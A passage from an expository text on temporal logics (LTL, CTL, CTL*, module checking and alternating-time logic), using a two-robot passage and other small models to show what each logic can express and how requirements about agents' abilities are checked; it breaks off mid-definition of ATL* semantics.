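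This error played a part in the dispute over linear and branching time. Proofs about programs often use the principle that, along any path, p is either eventually true or always false. Lamport saw it as an advantage of linear time that the principle is valid there but not on his branching reading. Emerson and Halpern replied that the branching formula he had considered, AF p ∨ AG ¬p, mistranslates the principle, and that A(F p ∨ G ¬p) is a correct translation. They blamed the mistake on using the same notation for both readings.

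The other error is to leave out the path quantifier. F in1 has no truth value at s0, because it is true on some paths from s0 and false on others. *Computation Tree Logic* (Clouston, 2025) explains that even X becomes ambiguous once time branches, since X in1 could mean that robot 1 is inside in all possible next states or only in some. In CTL*, every X, F, G and U must therefore be within the scope of an E or A, though not necessarily right after it.

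In practice, people write path formulas such as F in1 as requirements on a whole system. Under the usual convention, given in Kfoury's *Model-Checking* (2018), a system satisfies a path formula if every path from every initial state does. This is equivalent to putting an A in front of the formula, and it changes how negation works. Exactly one of ψ and ¬ψ is true on any single path, but a system can satisfy neither, as Baier and Katoen warn. The passage does not satisfy F in1, because the robots may stay outside for ever, and it does not satisfy ¬F in1, because robot 1 may go in.

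If a program reports that the passage fails F in1, the result written out in full is ¬AF in1, which is equivalent to EG ¬in1. This means that robot 1 stays out on at least one path. It doesn't mean that robot 1 never gets in, which would be AG ¬in1 and is false at s0. With the quantifiers written out, a formula and its negation can't both fail at the same state, but they can both fail for a system with several initial states if the formula is true at one of them and false at another.

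## What CTL* can express that LTL and CTL cannot

The formula AF in1 puts one A in front of a path formula and contains no other path quantifier. Formulas of this kind make up linear temporal logic (LTL), one of two smaller logics inside CTL*. The other is CTL, in which every temporal operator directly follows an E or an A. As grammars:

```
LTL    A ψ,  where  ψ ::= true | p | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ
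CTL    φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | EX φ | AX φ | E(φ U φ) | A(φ U φ)
```

EF, AF, EG and AG are abbreviations in CTL. For example, EF φ stands for E(true U φ). AG EF in1 is a CTL formula but not an LTL formula, because it contains an E. AFG in1 is an LTL formula but not a CTL formula, because its G directly follows an F instead of an A or E.

A state formula that is not in a logic may still be equivalent to one that is. Two state formulas are equivalent if they are true at the same states of every Kripke structure. AGF in1 is not a CTL formula, but it is equivalent to the CTL formula AG AF in1. E(F in1 ∧ F in2) is equivalent to the CTL formula EF(in1 ∧ EF in2) ∨ EF(in2 ∧ EF in1), which covers the two orders in which the robots can go in. A proof that a logic cannot express a requirement therefore has to rule out every formula of that logic.

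### Possibilities that LTL cannot express

Emerson and Halpern proved that no LTL formula is equivalent to EF p. They used two small models:

```
M     u → u or v      v → v      p is true only at v
M′    u → u                      p is false at u
```

EF p is true at u in M, because a path from u can go on to v, but it is false at u in M′. Suppose some LTL formula Aψ were equivalent to EF p. Then Aψ would be true at u in M, so ψ would be true on every path from u in M. The only path from u in M′ stays at u forever. This is also a path in M, so ψ would be true on it, and Aψ would be true at u in M′. But EF p is false there, so no LTL formula is equivalent to EF p.

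The proof works because an LTL formula that is true at a state stays true if we remove some of the paths from that state. If we delete the arrow from s0 to s1 in the passage example, every LTL requirement that was true at s0 remains true, although robot 1 can no longer enter the passage. Lamport proved a similar result in 1980, but he used a set of paths that no transition relation generates. Emerson and Halpern's version applies to ordinary Kripke structures.

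An LTL model checker can still decide whether EF p holds at a single state. EF p is the negation of AG ¬p, so the model checker can check AG ¬p and reverse the answer. This does not work for AG EF p, because LTL can express neither that formula nor its negation.

Suppose that robot 1 may break down while it is outside the passage, and that no basic fact records the breakdown:

```
State                          Next state may be     Facts true there
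s0  both out                   s0, s1, s2 or d0      empty
s1  robot 1 in                 s1 or s0              in1
s2  robot 2 in                 s2 or s0              in2
d0  both out, robot 1 broken   d0 or d2              empty
d2  robot 2 in, robot 1 broken d2 or d0              in2
```

The same label sequences can occur from s0 as in the original passage, because a robot that has broken down produces the same labels as one that always chooses to wait. Every LTL formula therefore has the same value at s0 in both models. AG EF in1 is true in the original and false here, since robot 1 can never get in from d0.

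*Which branching-time properties are effectively linear?* (2001) sorts CTL* formulas by this kind of test. It calls a formula "equi-linear" if the formula has the same truth value in any two models with the same label sequences. EF p is equi-linear even though LTL cannot express it, but AG EF p is not equi-linear.

### Path properties that CTL cannot express

A warehouse robot is working, and it may at any time go in for a repair. After the repair it never fails again:

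```
State                     Next state may be
w   working               w or r
r   under repair          f
f   working, repaired     f
```

AFG working is true at w because every path from w either stays there or passes through r and then stays at f, and the robot is working at both w and f. The nearest CTL formula, AF AG working, is false at w. It requires every path to reach a state from which the robot can no longer stop working. The path that stays at w never reaches one, because a repair is always possible there.

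The model shows only that one CTL formula is not equivalent to AFG p. Emerson and Halpern proved that no CTL formula is equivalent to EGF p, "on some path, p is true infinitely often". Since AFG p is the negation of EGF ¬p, CTL cannot express AFG p either.

The proof builds two models for every number i, and we can picture each model as a robot with a battery. The proposition p means "the robot is inside".

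- In Nᵢ, the battery is good for i visits. After each visit the robot comes out, and it can then wait outside for ever or, if a visit is left, go in again.
- In Mᵢ, the robot starts beside a charger and can go in and out without limit. Whenever it is outside, it can also wait, or leave the charger for good and continue as in Nᵢ₋₁.

EGF p is true at the start of Mᵢ and false at the start of Nᵢ, but any CTL formula with at most i symbols has the same value at both. The proof is by induction on the length of the formula. The robot's only extra option in Mᵢ is to return to a state with unlimited visits. In Nᵢ it can go on to a state with i − 1 visits left, and formulas with fewer than i symbols have the same value there as at a state with unlimited visits. Every operator in a CTL formula applies to shorter state formulas, so the extra option cannot change the formula's value. A CTL formula with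 i symbols that was equivalent to EGF p would have different values at the two starts, so no such formula exists.

One might hope to repair CTL by adding operators for "infinitely often" and "from some point on". These do make EGF p and AFG p expressible, but Emerson and Halpern proved that the extended logic still cannot express AF(p ∧ Xp), which requires every path to contain two consecutive states where p is true. They again built pairs of models, each from the pair before:

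```
M₁      a (p) → b (p) → d (not p) → d → ...
N₁      a (p) → d (not p) → d → ...
```

Mᵢ₊₁    a (p) → start of Mᵢ, start of Nᵢ, or b (not p);   b → start of Mᵢ
Nᵢ₊₁    a (p) → start of Mᵢ, start of Nᵢ, or b (not p);   b → start of Nᵢ
```

A path that goes directly from a to the start of Mᵢ or Nᵢ immediately has two consecutive p-states, so whether the requirement is true depends only on the paths through b. In one model b leads to Mᵢ, where the requirement is true, and in the other it leads to Nᵢ, where it is false. To tell the models apart, a CTL formula would have to distinguish Mᵢ from Nᵢ after b, but in both models a can also lead directly to either of them, so each new layer requires a longer formula. The added operators do not help because every path eventually stays at d forever, so "infinitely often q" is true exactly when q is true at d.

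### Requirements for agents

The table lists common kinds of requirement, the smaller logics that can express them, and their truth values at s0 of the passage example.

| Kind | Formula | Expressible in | In the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | AG ¬(in1 ∧ in2) | LTL and CTL | true |
| Response | AG(in2 → AF empty) | LTL and CTL | false: robot 2 may stay inside |
| Recurrence | AGF empty | LTL and CTL | false, for the same reason |
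| Recoverability | AG EF empty | CTL only | true |
| Recovery in one step | AG EX empty | CTL only | true: every state has an arrow to s0 |
| Stability | AFG ¬in2 | LTL only | false: robot 2 may keep returning |
| Possible recurrence | EGF in1 | neither | true |

Recoverability is the most common requirement that needs branching time. *Formal Specification* (Tripakis, 2019) gives the example "it is possible to recover from any fault", which in CTL is AG(fault → EF ok).

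Kong and Lomuscio give a requirement that neither LTL nor CTL can express. In their example of trains in a tunnel, every path must reach a point after which, whenever a train is broken, the controller knows this and can evict the train at the next step. Without the knowledge condition, the formula for one train is AFG(broken → EX ¬tunnel). CTL cannot express the AFG part, and LTL cannot express the EX part. Kong and Lomuscio attribute the difficulty to the mixture of A and E, but the CTL formula AG EF empty mixes them too.

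### Fairness as an assumption

A fairness condition describes a path, so CTL* can use it to restrict a requirement to fair paths. A(fair → ψ) means that ψ is true on every fair path, and E(fair ∧ ψ) means that ψ is true on some fair path. The second formula uses ∧ because E(fair → ψ) would be true whenever an unfair path existed.

An engineer might try to guarantee that robot 1 gets into the passage by assuming that it takes its opportunities. If the passage is empty again and again, robot 1 goes in again and again:

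```
A((GF empty → GF in1) → F in1)
```

The formula is false at s0. On the path s0, s2, s2, s2, ..., robot 2 enters and stays inside for ever. The passage is not empty infinitely often, so the assumption is true on this path without requiring anything of robot 1, which never gets in. The engineer also has to assume that robot 2 is outside infinitely often:

```
A(((GF empty → GF in1) ∧ GF ¬in2) → F in1)
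```

This formula is true. If robot 1 never went in, every state on the path would be s0 or s2. Since robot 2 is outside infinitely often, the passage would be empty infinitely often, so robot 1 would have to go in, which is a contradiction. The result is only as reliable as its two assumptions, which both concern what the robots choose to do. At least one path should also satisfy the assumptions, because otherwise a formula of the form A(fair → ψ) is true whatever ψ is. Here, the path that alternates between s0 and s1 satisfies them.

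The assumption GF empty → GF in1 is a case of strong fairness, under which an agent that has the opportunity infinitely often must use it infinitely often. Weak fairness, FG empty → GF in1, requires this only if the opportunity eventually becomes permanent. If robot 2 enters and leaves infinitely often, the passage is never permanently empty, so weak fairness allows robot 1 to stay out forever.

Vardi (1998), in *Linear vs. Branching Time*, names strong fairness as an important behaviour that CTL cannot specify. This follows from the fact that CTL cannot express AFG p. If CTL could express A(GF p → GF q), setting q to false would give a CTL formula for AFG ¬p. Because of this limit, Emerson and Lei state the fairness condition outside the CTL formula.

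Lamport also considered a short-term fairness condition, which requires a process to get its turn within a certain number of steps, and noted that neither of his logics could express it. CTL* can express it for any fixed number of steps using the operator X. For example, AG(in1 ∨ X in1 ∨ XX in1 ∨ XXX in1) means that robot 1 is never outside for more than three states in a row.

### Models that CTL* cannot distinguish

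Some differences between models make no difference to any CTL* formula. Two states are bisimilar if one can pair states of the two models, including these two, so that:

- paired states have the same basic facts, and
- whenever one of two paired states has a step to some state, the other has a step to a state paired with it.

Suppose a modeller splits s0 of the passage example by adding a state j for the case in which the robots have just blocked each other. No basic fact distinguishes j from s0, and from either state the next may be s0, j, s1 or s2. Pairing the old s0 with both the new s0 and j, and each other state with its counterpart, meets both conditions for bisimulation, so the three-state and four-state models satisfy the same CTL* formulas. If the modeller then adds a fact "jammed" that is true only at j, the models are no longer bisimilar.

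To check whether two finite models are bisimilar, one can start with all pairs of states that have the same facts and remove any pair in which one state has a step that the other cannot match. Removing a pair may leave steps in other pairs unmatched, so the process repeats until nothing changes. Comparing the passage with the breakdown model removes the pair of s0 and d0 first, because s0 has a step to a state with robot 1 inside and d0 does not. The next round removes the pair of starting states, because the breakdown model has a step from its starting state to d0 and no remaining pair contains d0.

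Browne, Clarke and Grümberg (1988) proved that bisimilar states satisfy the same CTL* formulas. Each path from one state has a path from the other that matches it step by step, so an E formula true at one state is true at the other. They also proved that if a CTL* formula distinguishes two finite models, some CTL formula does too. This is compatible with the result that CTL cannot express EGF p. For each pair of battery models, some CTL formula is true in one and false in the other, but that formula has to grow with i, whereas EGF p distinguishes every pair.

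It follows that one CTL formula can describe a finite model completely, up to bisimilarity. For the passage this formula is short because each state has its own label:

```
empty ∧ AG(exactly one of empty, in1, in2 is true)
      ∧ AG(empty → EX empty ∧ EX in1 ∧ EX in2)
      ∧ AG(in1 → EX in1 ∧ EX empty ∧ AX ¬in2)
      ∧ AG(in2 → EX in2 ∧ EX empty ∧ AX ¬in1)
```

LTL cannot express that several choices remain open at a given moment. Farzan reproduces a textbook example of two vending machines. One takes the money and then delivers soda or beer. The other blocks one of its two buttons when it takes the money, so only one drink is still possible. Both produce the same sequences of payments and drinks, but the CTL formula AX(EX soda ∧ EX beer), evaluated at the moment of payment, is true only of the first.

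Browne and colleagues also considered formulas without X. In a system of several agents, X refers to the next step of the whole system, not of a particular agent. If a third robot elsewhere in the warehouse takes a step while the other two stand still, X in1 may change value even though nothing has happened near the passage. Formulas without X keep the same truth value when states on a path repeat a finite number of times, so an engineer who avoids X can replace part of a system with a simpler part that has fewer intermediate steps.

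### The dispute over linear and branching time

CTL* contains both LTL and CTL, but in 1980 Lamport had already rejected as a "misguided notion" the idea that a more expressive system is always better. He argued that the purpose of a temporal logic is to hide irrelevant details, and he left out the next-time operator X for this reason. He preferred linear time because he distinguished between two uses of branching. In a nondeterministic algorithm, a machine in effect pursues all possibilities and succeeds if one of them does, so the existence of a successful path matters. In a model of a concurrent program, the branches stand for different orders of events, only one of which will occur.

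Emerson and Halpern objected that Lamport had compared only two particular logics. They proved that CTL with the "infinitely often" operators can express everything in Lamport's linear logic, including strong fairness, which he had used in his argument. They thought linear time adequate for verifying finished programs but not for specifying alternatives, and they noted that a logic whose formulas all begin with A cannot state that a program violates a property on some execution. They advised choosing the part of CTL* that suits the application. Emerson and Lei similarly argued that the real question is which path formulas to allow after E and A, since checking CTL* takes about as much computation as checking LTL.

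CTL was the dominant specification language in industry when Moshe Vardi of Rice University renewed the case for linear time in *Branching vs. Linear Time: Final Showdown* (2001). He argued that engineers find CTL unintuitive, that it does not suit reasoning about a system part by part, and that it is incompatible with semi-formal verification, which combines proof with methods such as simulation. The passage example illustrates the last problem. A single recorded run with both robots inside refutes the safety requirement, but no recorded run can refute EF in1, because robot 1 might have entered on another run.

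Vardi did not consider LTL sufficient either. For example, LTL cannot require a fact to be true at every second state without constraining the states in between. CTL* has the same limitation, because in a model with only one path, E and A make no difference and every CTL* formula reduces to an LTL formula.

The hardware industry later chose a linear core. *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, Vardi's slides for a 2025 talk, describes a standardisation effort that began in 2000 and considered four languages, including IBM's Sugar, which used branching time, and Intel's ForSpec, which used linear time. The resulting standard, PSL, combines LTL with regular expressions (patterns that describe sequences of steps) and has a branching-time extension. Vardi helped design ForSpec, so this is a participant's account. He also quotes a 2009 email from Clarke, who had introduced CTL with Emerson: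 "I no longer want to be considered a proponent of Branching Time Logic." The slides recommend replacing LTL with linear dynamic logic, which builds regular expressions into the temporal operators.

This history is strong evidence that hardware engineers mostly need guarantees about every run of a circuit. It is less relevant to requirements that an option stay open, such as that a robot can always recover from a fault.

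Branching time remained the usual choice in research on multi-agent systems. Kong and Lomuscio found "no compelling reason" for this. The earliest work on checking what agents know over time used LTL, but the first tools supported CTL, and Kong and Lomuscio suggest that the later emphasis on CTL may be an accident. They extended MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems that had supported only CTL with knowledge operators, to all of CTL* with knowledge, so that engineers can check linear-time requirements, branching-time requirements and mixed ones such as the train requirement.

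## Why "some path exists" does not mean "an agent can"

When the passage is empty, EF in1 is true, but the step from s0 to s1 happens only if robot 1 moves and robot 2 stays where it is. EF in1 therefore means only that robot 1 would get in if both robots chose suitable actions, not that robot 1 can get in on its own. In a larger system, the environment would also have to act suitably.

Replacing E with A makes the claim too strong, because AF in1 requires robot 1 to get in even on the paths where it never tries. An agent can bring something about if it has a way of acting that leads there whatever the others do. Neither quantifier has this meaning, as two formulas at s0 show:

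| What happens | On some path? | On all paths? | Can robot 1 guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F in1: robot 1 gets in | yes | no | no, robot 2 can keep it out |
| G ¬in1: robot 1 stays out for ever | yes | no | yes, by never moving |

The answers for E and A are the same in both rows, but robot 1's ability differs. In general, we can conclude only that an agent can guarantee whatever happens on all paths, and that whatever it can guarantee happens on at least one path.

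*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) distinguishes "collaborative possibility", which E expresses, from "adversarial possibility", which an agent has whatever the others do. Its example is a protocol for the memory shared by the processors of the Gigamax computer. No processor should ever be permanently blocked from a memory cell, and the engineers who checked the protocol wrote this requirement as AG(EF read ∧ EF write). The formula requires only that the processors, acting together, could always let a given processor read and write. A design in which the others can shut that processor out forever can still satisfy it.

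The difference also matters to an engineer who checks the parts of a system separately. Robot 1 alone in the warehouse satisfies EF in1, but the combined system does not satisfy it if a second robot parks in the passage and never leaves. Alur and colleagues point out that EF φ can hold for a component but fail for the system that contains it, whereas a result that the component can enforce also holds in the larger system.

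If a central controller decides every step for both robots, it can choose any path in the tree, so EF in1 means that the controller can get robot 1 inside. Once a second agent or an unpredictable environment affects the next state, the existence of a path no longer means that an agent can make it happen. Rao and Georgeff treated the branches as an agent's options, but Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, judge CTL-based logics of belief, desire and intention generally too weak to represent ability. They think these logics have succeeded mainly in stating how a rational agent's beliefs, goals and intentions should fit together.

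### One changed rule

Perhaps a cleverer CTL* formula could express what EF in1 does not. A small change to the passage example rules this out. So far, two robots that both try to enter have blocked each other. Suppose that robot 1 now has right of way, so that if both are outside and both move, robot 1 goes in and robot 2 stays out. Only one entry for s0 changes:

| Rule at s0 | Both stay | Only robot 1 moves | Only robot 2 moves | Both move |
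|---|---|---|---|---|
| They block each other | s0 | s1 | s2 | s0 |
| Robot 1 has right of way | s0 | s1 | s2 | s1 |

Under either rule, the state after s0 may be s0, s1 or s2. The new rule changes neither the labels nor what can happen at s1 and s2, where one robot is already inside. Both sets of rules therefore produce the same Kripke structure, with three states and seven arrows. The truth of a CTL* formula at a state depends only on that structure, so every CTL* formula has the same truth value at every state under both rules.

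But robot 1's abilities differ between the two rules. With right of way, it can enter from s0 in one step, because whenever it moves the next state is s1, whatever robot 2 does. Under the blocking rule, it cannot guarantee entry, because robot 2 may make the same choice as robot 1 each time they are at s0. If both stay or both move, the next state is s0 again, so however robot 1 behaves, there is a path on which it waits outside for ever.

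Robot 2 can keep robot 1 out without guessing robot 1's choices. Robot 2 moves whenever it is outside and stays once it is in. Every step from s0 then leads to s0 or s2, and every step from s2 leads back to s2, so robot 1 never enters.

No CTL* formula means "robot 1 can guarantee that it gets in". Such a formula would have to be true at s0 when robot 1 has right of way and false at s0 when the robots block each other, but every CTL* formula has the same value at s0 in both cases. Adding more basic facts about the three states would not help, since the states are the same under both rules.

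A modeller can get further by storing the robots' actions in the states. Let "tried1" be true whenever robot 1 tried to enter in the step just taken. At s0, the formula

```
EX tried1 ∧ AX(tried1 → in1)
```

is true under the right-of-way rule and false under the blocking rule. It means that robot 1 may try to enter and that, if it tries, it gets in. This works because the formula names the action. For a task of many steps, a formula of this kind would have to describe what robot 1 does in each of them, so it could test one way of behaving but not ask whether any suitable one exists. It also presupposes that robot 1 chooses its own action.

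### Trying one's best to reach a goal

The same problem arises for a single agent if its actions have uncertain results. In *Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions*, Baral and Zhao (2004) asked how to instruct a robot to "try your best to reach p" when it may be impossible to guarantee p. Their example has five states, called t1 to t5 here. The agent starts at t1, and p is true only at t4.

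| State | Actions and where each may lead |
|---|---|
| t1 | a1: to t2 or t3; a6: to t5 |
| t2 | a2: to t4; a5: to t4 or t5; a7: to t4, or stay at t2 |
| t3 | a3: to t4 or t5; a4: to t5 |
| t4 | p is true here |
| t5 | a dead end |

In every state, the agent can also do nothing and stay where it is. It cannot foresee where an action will lead, so it needs a policy, which assigns actions to states, instead of a fixed list of actions. If the policy assigns no action to a state, the agent does nothing there.

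As a goal, EF p is too weak. It is true at t1 because a1 followed by a2 may lead to t4, and it remains true at t1 even if the agent then takes a6 into the dead end. AF p is too strong. At t2, the agent can guarantee p by taking a2, but AF p is false there because other paths use a5 and end at t5, or wait at t2 forever. Both problems arise because E and A range over everything the agent might do in the domain, including the actions it has decided against.

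Baral and Zhao therefore added two quantifiers, Eπ and Aπ, to CTL* and called the result π-CTL*, where π stands for the policy that the agent is following. The semantics uses two relations between states. R contains a step from s to s′ if some action at s may lead to s′. Rπ contains the step only if the action that π chooses at s may lead to s′. E and A still range over the paths of R, while Eπ and Aπ range over the paths of Rπ. The other clauses are the same as in CTL*.

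These quantifiers can express several goals at t1. Every policy except the one that takes a6 satisfies Eπ F p, "the policy may reach p". No policy satisfies Aπ F p, "the policy is certain to reach p", because the only useful action at t1 is a1, which may lead to t3, where no action guarantees p. No policy satisfies Aπ G Eπ F p, "p remains possible at every point while the agent follows the policy", either, because even the better action at t3 may lead to t5.

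A goal that asks for as much as the situation allows has to combine both kinds of quantifier:

```
Aπ G(EF p → Eπ F p)
```

The formula requires that, at every state the agent may reach by following its policy, if any actions at all could still lead to p, then the policy itself may still lead to p. At t5, EF p is false, so the formula demands nothing there. An agent that took a reasonable risk and was unlucky has still met the goal. The seven policies that Baral and Zhao consider fare as follows from t1:

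| Policy | At t1 | At t2 | At t3 | Satisfies the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π1 | a1 | a2 | a3 | yes |
| π2 | a1 | a5 | a3 | yes |
| π3 | a6 | – | – | no: it gives up p at t1 |
| π4 | a1 | a2 | a4 | no: it gives up p at t3 |
| π5 | a1 | a5 | a4 | no: it gives up p at t3 |
| π6 | a1 | a7 | a3 | yes |
| π7 | a1 | a7 | a4 | no: it gives up p at t3 |

The formula does not distinguish the three accepted policies, but Baral and Zhao rank them π1, π6, π2, from best to worst. If the agent arrives at t2, π1 takes it to p for certain. Under π6 it can keep trying and never loses the chance to reach p, while π2 may needlessly put it in the dead end.

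### Asking whether a better policy exists

To accept π1 and reject the other two, a goal would have to require the agent to guarantee p wherever p can be guaranteed. Baral and Zhao later proved, in *Goal Specification, Non-determinism and Quantifying over Policies* (2006), that π-CTL* cannot express this requirement. Their proof works like the changed rule in the passage, using two small domains that each have a state where p is false and a state where p is true. In both, the action a2 may take the agent from the first state to p or leave it where it is. One domain also has an action a1, which is certain to lead to p.

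Adding a1 creates no new step, because a2 could already lead to p. If an agent's policy is always to take a2, the two domains have the same paths overall and the same paths under the policy, so every π-CTL* formula has the same truth value in both. But the agent is doing its best only in the domain without a1.

Baral and Zhao responded with a further logic, P-CTL*, which can quantify over policies. EP means "there is a policy such that", and Eπ and Aπ inside its scope refer to the new policy. EP Aπ F p then means that the agent has a policy that guarantees p, which is the claim about ability that EF p only resembles. "Try your best" becomes a combination of three conditions on every state that the agent may reach:

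- If some policy guarantees p, the agent's policy guarantees it.
- If some policy keeps p possible at every point, the agent's policy does too.
- If some policy may reach p, the agent's policy may reach it.

Of the seven policies, only π1 satisfies all three conditions. The first condition is not enough on its own, because π3 also satisfies it. No policy guarantees p from t1 or t5, so an agent that goes directly to the dead end never reaches a state where the condition applies.

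Quantifying over policies also lets a specification require an ability that the agent may never use. Suppose a robot should reach its destination, where q is true, and until then should always be able to switch to a plan that is certain to take it to a charger, where p is true. In P-CTL* this is Aπ((EP Aπ F p) U q). The robot can satisfy this formula without ever visiting the charger. Baral and Zhao argue that such goals do not arise for the programs for which computer scientists developed temporal logic, since nobody asks a program to try its best to sort a list.

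Planning research keeps these distinctions. A weak policy may reach the goal, a strong policy always reaches it, and a strong-cyclic policy reaches it as long as the agent does not stay forever in a loop it could leave. At t2, a7 gives a strong-cyclic policy. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals based on alpha-CTL* (dos Santos, de Barros and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that finds all three kinds. Its logic, α-CTL, labels each arrow with its action and redefines "for all" so that "p is true in all next states" is true if some action leads only to states where p is true. If robot 1 is the agent and robot 2's moves are treated as uncertainty about the results, the α-CTL formula for "robot 1 is inside in all next states" is true at s0 under the right-of-way rule and false under the blocking rule. In tests on four standard planning domains, a version of the planner that handles sets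 of states at once solved every task.

### Checking a formula against every environment

Another way to deal with an uncooperative environment is to keep the formulas of CTL* and change when a system satisfies them. Kupferman and Vardi (1996), in *Module Checking*, begin with two drink machines. The first boils water and then serves coffee or tea at random. The second boils water, asks the customer to choose, and serves the chosen drink. Their computation trees are identical, so under the ordinary semantics both machines satisfy AG EF tea, "it is always possible that the machine will serve tea". But if every customer of the second machine prefers coffee, it will never serve tea.

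A system whose behaviour depends only on its own state, like the machine that chooses at random, is closed, while the machine that asks its customers is an open system. To check open systems correctly, Kupferman and Vardi divide the states of a Kripke structure into system states and environment states and call the result a module. All next states remain possible from a system state, but at an environment state the environment may disable any of them as long as it leaves at least one. It may choose differently each time the system returns to that state, as a new customer might.

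Each way the environment can disable options cuts some branches off the computation tree. Ordinary model checking evaluates the formula only on the complete tree, which is the case where the environment disables nothing. Module checking requires the formula to hold in every tree the environment can produce. There are usually infinitely many such trees, because a single environment state with two options is enough to produce infinitely many if the system can keep returning to it.

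Jamroga and Murano (2014), in *On Module Checking and Strategies*, illustrate the definition with a cash machine:

```
State     Who chooses      Next state may be
start     the machine      start or choice
choice    the customers    put, get or check
put       the machine      start
get       the machine      start
check     the machine      start
```

Customers can put money in, get money out or check their balance. In the complete tree, EF put is true at the start, since somebody may deposit money. But it may be that no customer ever wants to deposit money. Such customers disable "put" every time, so the resulting tree contains no deposit and the module does not satisfy EF put. It does not satisfy ¬EF put either, because other customers do make deposits. It does satisfy EF(put ∨ get ∨ check), since the machine can always go on to "choice", where the customer must choose one of the three.

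Module checking tests whether a deposit remains possible whoever the customers are, so the failure of EF put is not a fault in the cash machine. If its designer only wants to know whether the machine offers deposits, the right test is an ordinary check of AG(choice → EX put), which is true.

For formulas such as EF put, module checking amounts to asking what the system can guarantee. Kupferman and Vardi give a procedure that marks states as safe:

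1. Mark every state where p is true.
2. Mark a system state if at least one of its next states has a mark.
3. Mark an environment state if all of its next states have marks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The module satisfies EF p exactly when the initial state ends up marked. From a marked state, the system can always choose a next state that was marked earlier, and any next state the environment chooses was also marked earlier, so p becomes true after finitely many steps. In the cash machine, only "put" is marked. The state "choice" could be marked only if "get" and "check" were marked as well, but those lead back to "start", which could be marked only through "choice".

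The same procedure detects the changed rule in the passage. In a module, each state belongs to one side, whereas at s0 both robots choose at once. We can split the step in two and let robot 1 commit itself before robot 2 replies. Giving robot 2 the last word makes no difference to what robot 1 can guarantee, since its choice has to work against every reply anyway. With robot 1 as the system and robot 2 as the environment, the module looks like this:

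```
State                  Who chooses   Next state if they   Next state if robot 1
                                     block each other     has right of way
s0  both out           robot 1       m or w               m or w
m   robot 1 moves      robot 2       s0 or s1             s1
w   robot 1 waits      robot 2       s0 or s2             s0 or s2
s1  robot 1 in         robot 1       s1 or s0             s1 or s0
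s2  robot 2 in         robot 2       s2 or s0             s2 or s0
```

For EF in1, the procedure first marks s1. If robot 1 has right of way, the procedure then marks m, because m leads only to s1, and s0, because robot 1 can choose m there. If the robots block each other, m can also lead to s0, which is unmarked, and w leads there too, so the procedure marks neither action. The marking stops at s1, so the module does not satisfy EF in1. In the ordinary sense, EF in1 is true at s0 under both rules.

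Requirements whose only path quantifier is A do not need module checking, because they stay true when the environment removes paths. Model checking and module checking therefore give the same result for the safety requirement AG ¬(in1 ∧ in2) and for every LTL formula.

Module checking tests whether a formula holds under every possible removal of branches. More recent logics let an agent remove branches deliberately. *On Angels and Demons* (Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann, 2026) studies a "demon" that can permanently delete transitions and an "angel" that can add them, each within a cost limit, while a "traveller" moves through the model. In one example, a user who mistypes a password gets stuck in an error state. The security engineer who controls the system can act as the angel and add a transition back to the login page, so the user can always leave the error state in one step. But the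 engineer has no strategy that ensures the user leaves, because adding a path does not force the user to take it.

### What module checking costs

Having to consider every environment makes the computation much harder. Jamroga and Murano give these figures, which combine the results of Kupferman and Vardi with earlier work on model checking:

| Logic | Model checking | Module checking |
|---|---|---|
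| CTL | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| CTL* | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input, and PSPACE contains the problems it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. EXPTIME allows the time to grow exponentially, and 2EXPTIME allows the exponent itself to grow exponentially.

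The upper bounds come from automata on infinite trees. Kupferman and Vardi build one automaton that accepts exactly the trees the environment can produce and another that accepts exactly the trees in which the formula is false. The module satisfies the formula if the two automata accept no tree in common. The complexity is high because the second automaton's size grows exponentially with the length of a CTL formula and doubly exponentially with the length of a CTL* formula.

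No method can do fundamentally better, because module checking is provably at least as hard as deciding whether a formula is true in at least one model. For a formula with one basic fact, q, the proof uses a module in which every main state leads to every other and also to a side state of its own. At the side state, the environment decides whether a route stays open to a special state where q is true. An open route means that q is true at the main state, and a closed one means that it is false. Every way of disabling options then corresponds to one way of distributing q over the tree. Checking the module against all environments in effect tries every distribution, which shows whether any of them makes the original formula true.

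These complexity bounds are less forbidding in practice than they look. Bozzelli and Murano (2017) note in *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* that for a formula of fixed length, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the module, and that large models are more common than long formulas. The marking procedure for EF p takes time proportional to the size of the module, as does checking AG EF p, which requires every reachable state to be marked. According to Kupferman and Vardi, these two formulas express by far the most popular CTL requirements that cannot be written with A alone.

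Research on module checking declined soon after it began. Bozzelli and Murano attribute this to a common belief that module checking was a special case of checking formulas about strategies. Jamroga and Murano disproved that belief in 2014.

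## Replacing path quantifiers with strategies

Module checking sets one system against one environment, and its formulas cannot refer to particular agents. In a warehouse with five robots, an engineer may want to require that robots 1 and 2 can clear the passage together, whatever the other three do. The alternating-time temporal logic ATL* can express this because it replaces E and A with a quantifier ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ for every group, or coalition, C of agents. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F empty means that robots 1 and 2 have a strategy that ensures the passage is empty at some point. Alur and colleagues introduced ATL* together with ATL, the fragment in which every temporal operator directly follows a quantifier, as in CTL.

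### Concurrent game structures and strategies

A Kripke structure does not record who chose what, so ATL* needs a richer model. A concurrent game structure consists of:

- a finite set of agents and a finite set of states, with a label for each state that lists the facts true there
- for each agent and state, the actions open to the agent there, always at least one
- a transition function, which gives the next state for each state and each joint action.

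The table of joint actions for the passage example is already a structure of this kind. A Kripke structure is the special case with a single agent who picks every next state.

The transition function also specifies what agents can react to. In an example by Alur and colleagues, a process sets a variable x at each step and its environment sets a variable y. The environment can keep the two equal if its choice of y may depend on the new value of x, but not otherwise, even though the possible paths are the same in both cases.

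A strategy tells an agent what to do. With perfect recall, it assigns an action to every finite sequence of states that may have occurred so far. A memoryless strategy assigns an action to each state and ignores how the system got there. Suppose every agent in C has a strategy, and call these strategies f together. The outcome set out(s, f) contains every path from s on which the agents in C follow f at each step while the others take any actions open to them. The new clause is:

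```
s ⊨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ   exactly when the agents in C have strategies f
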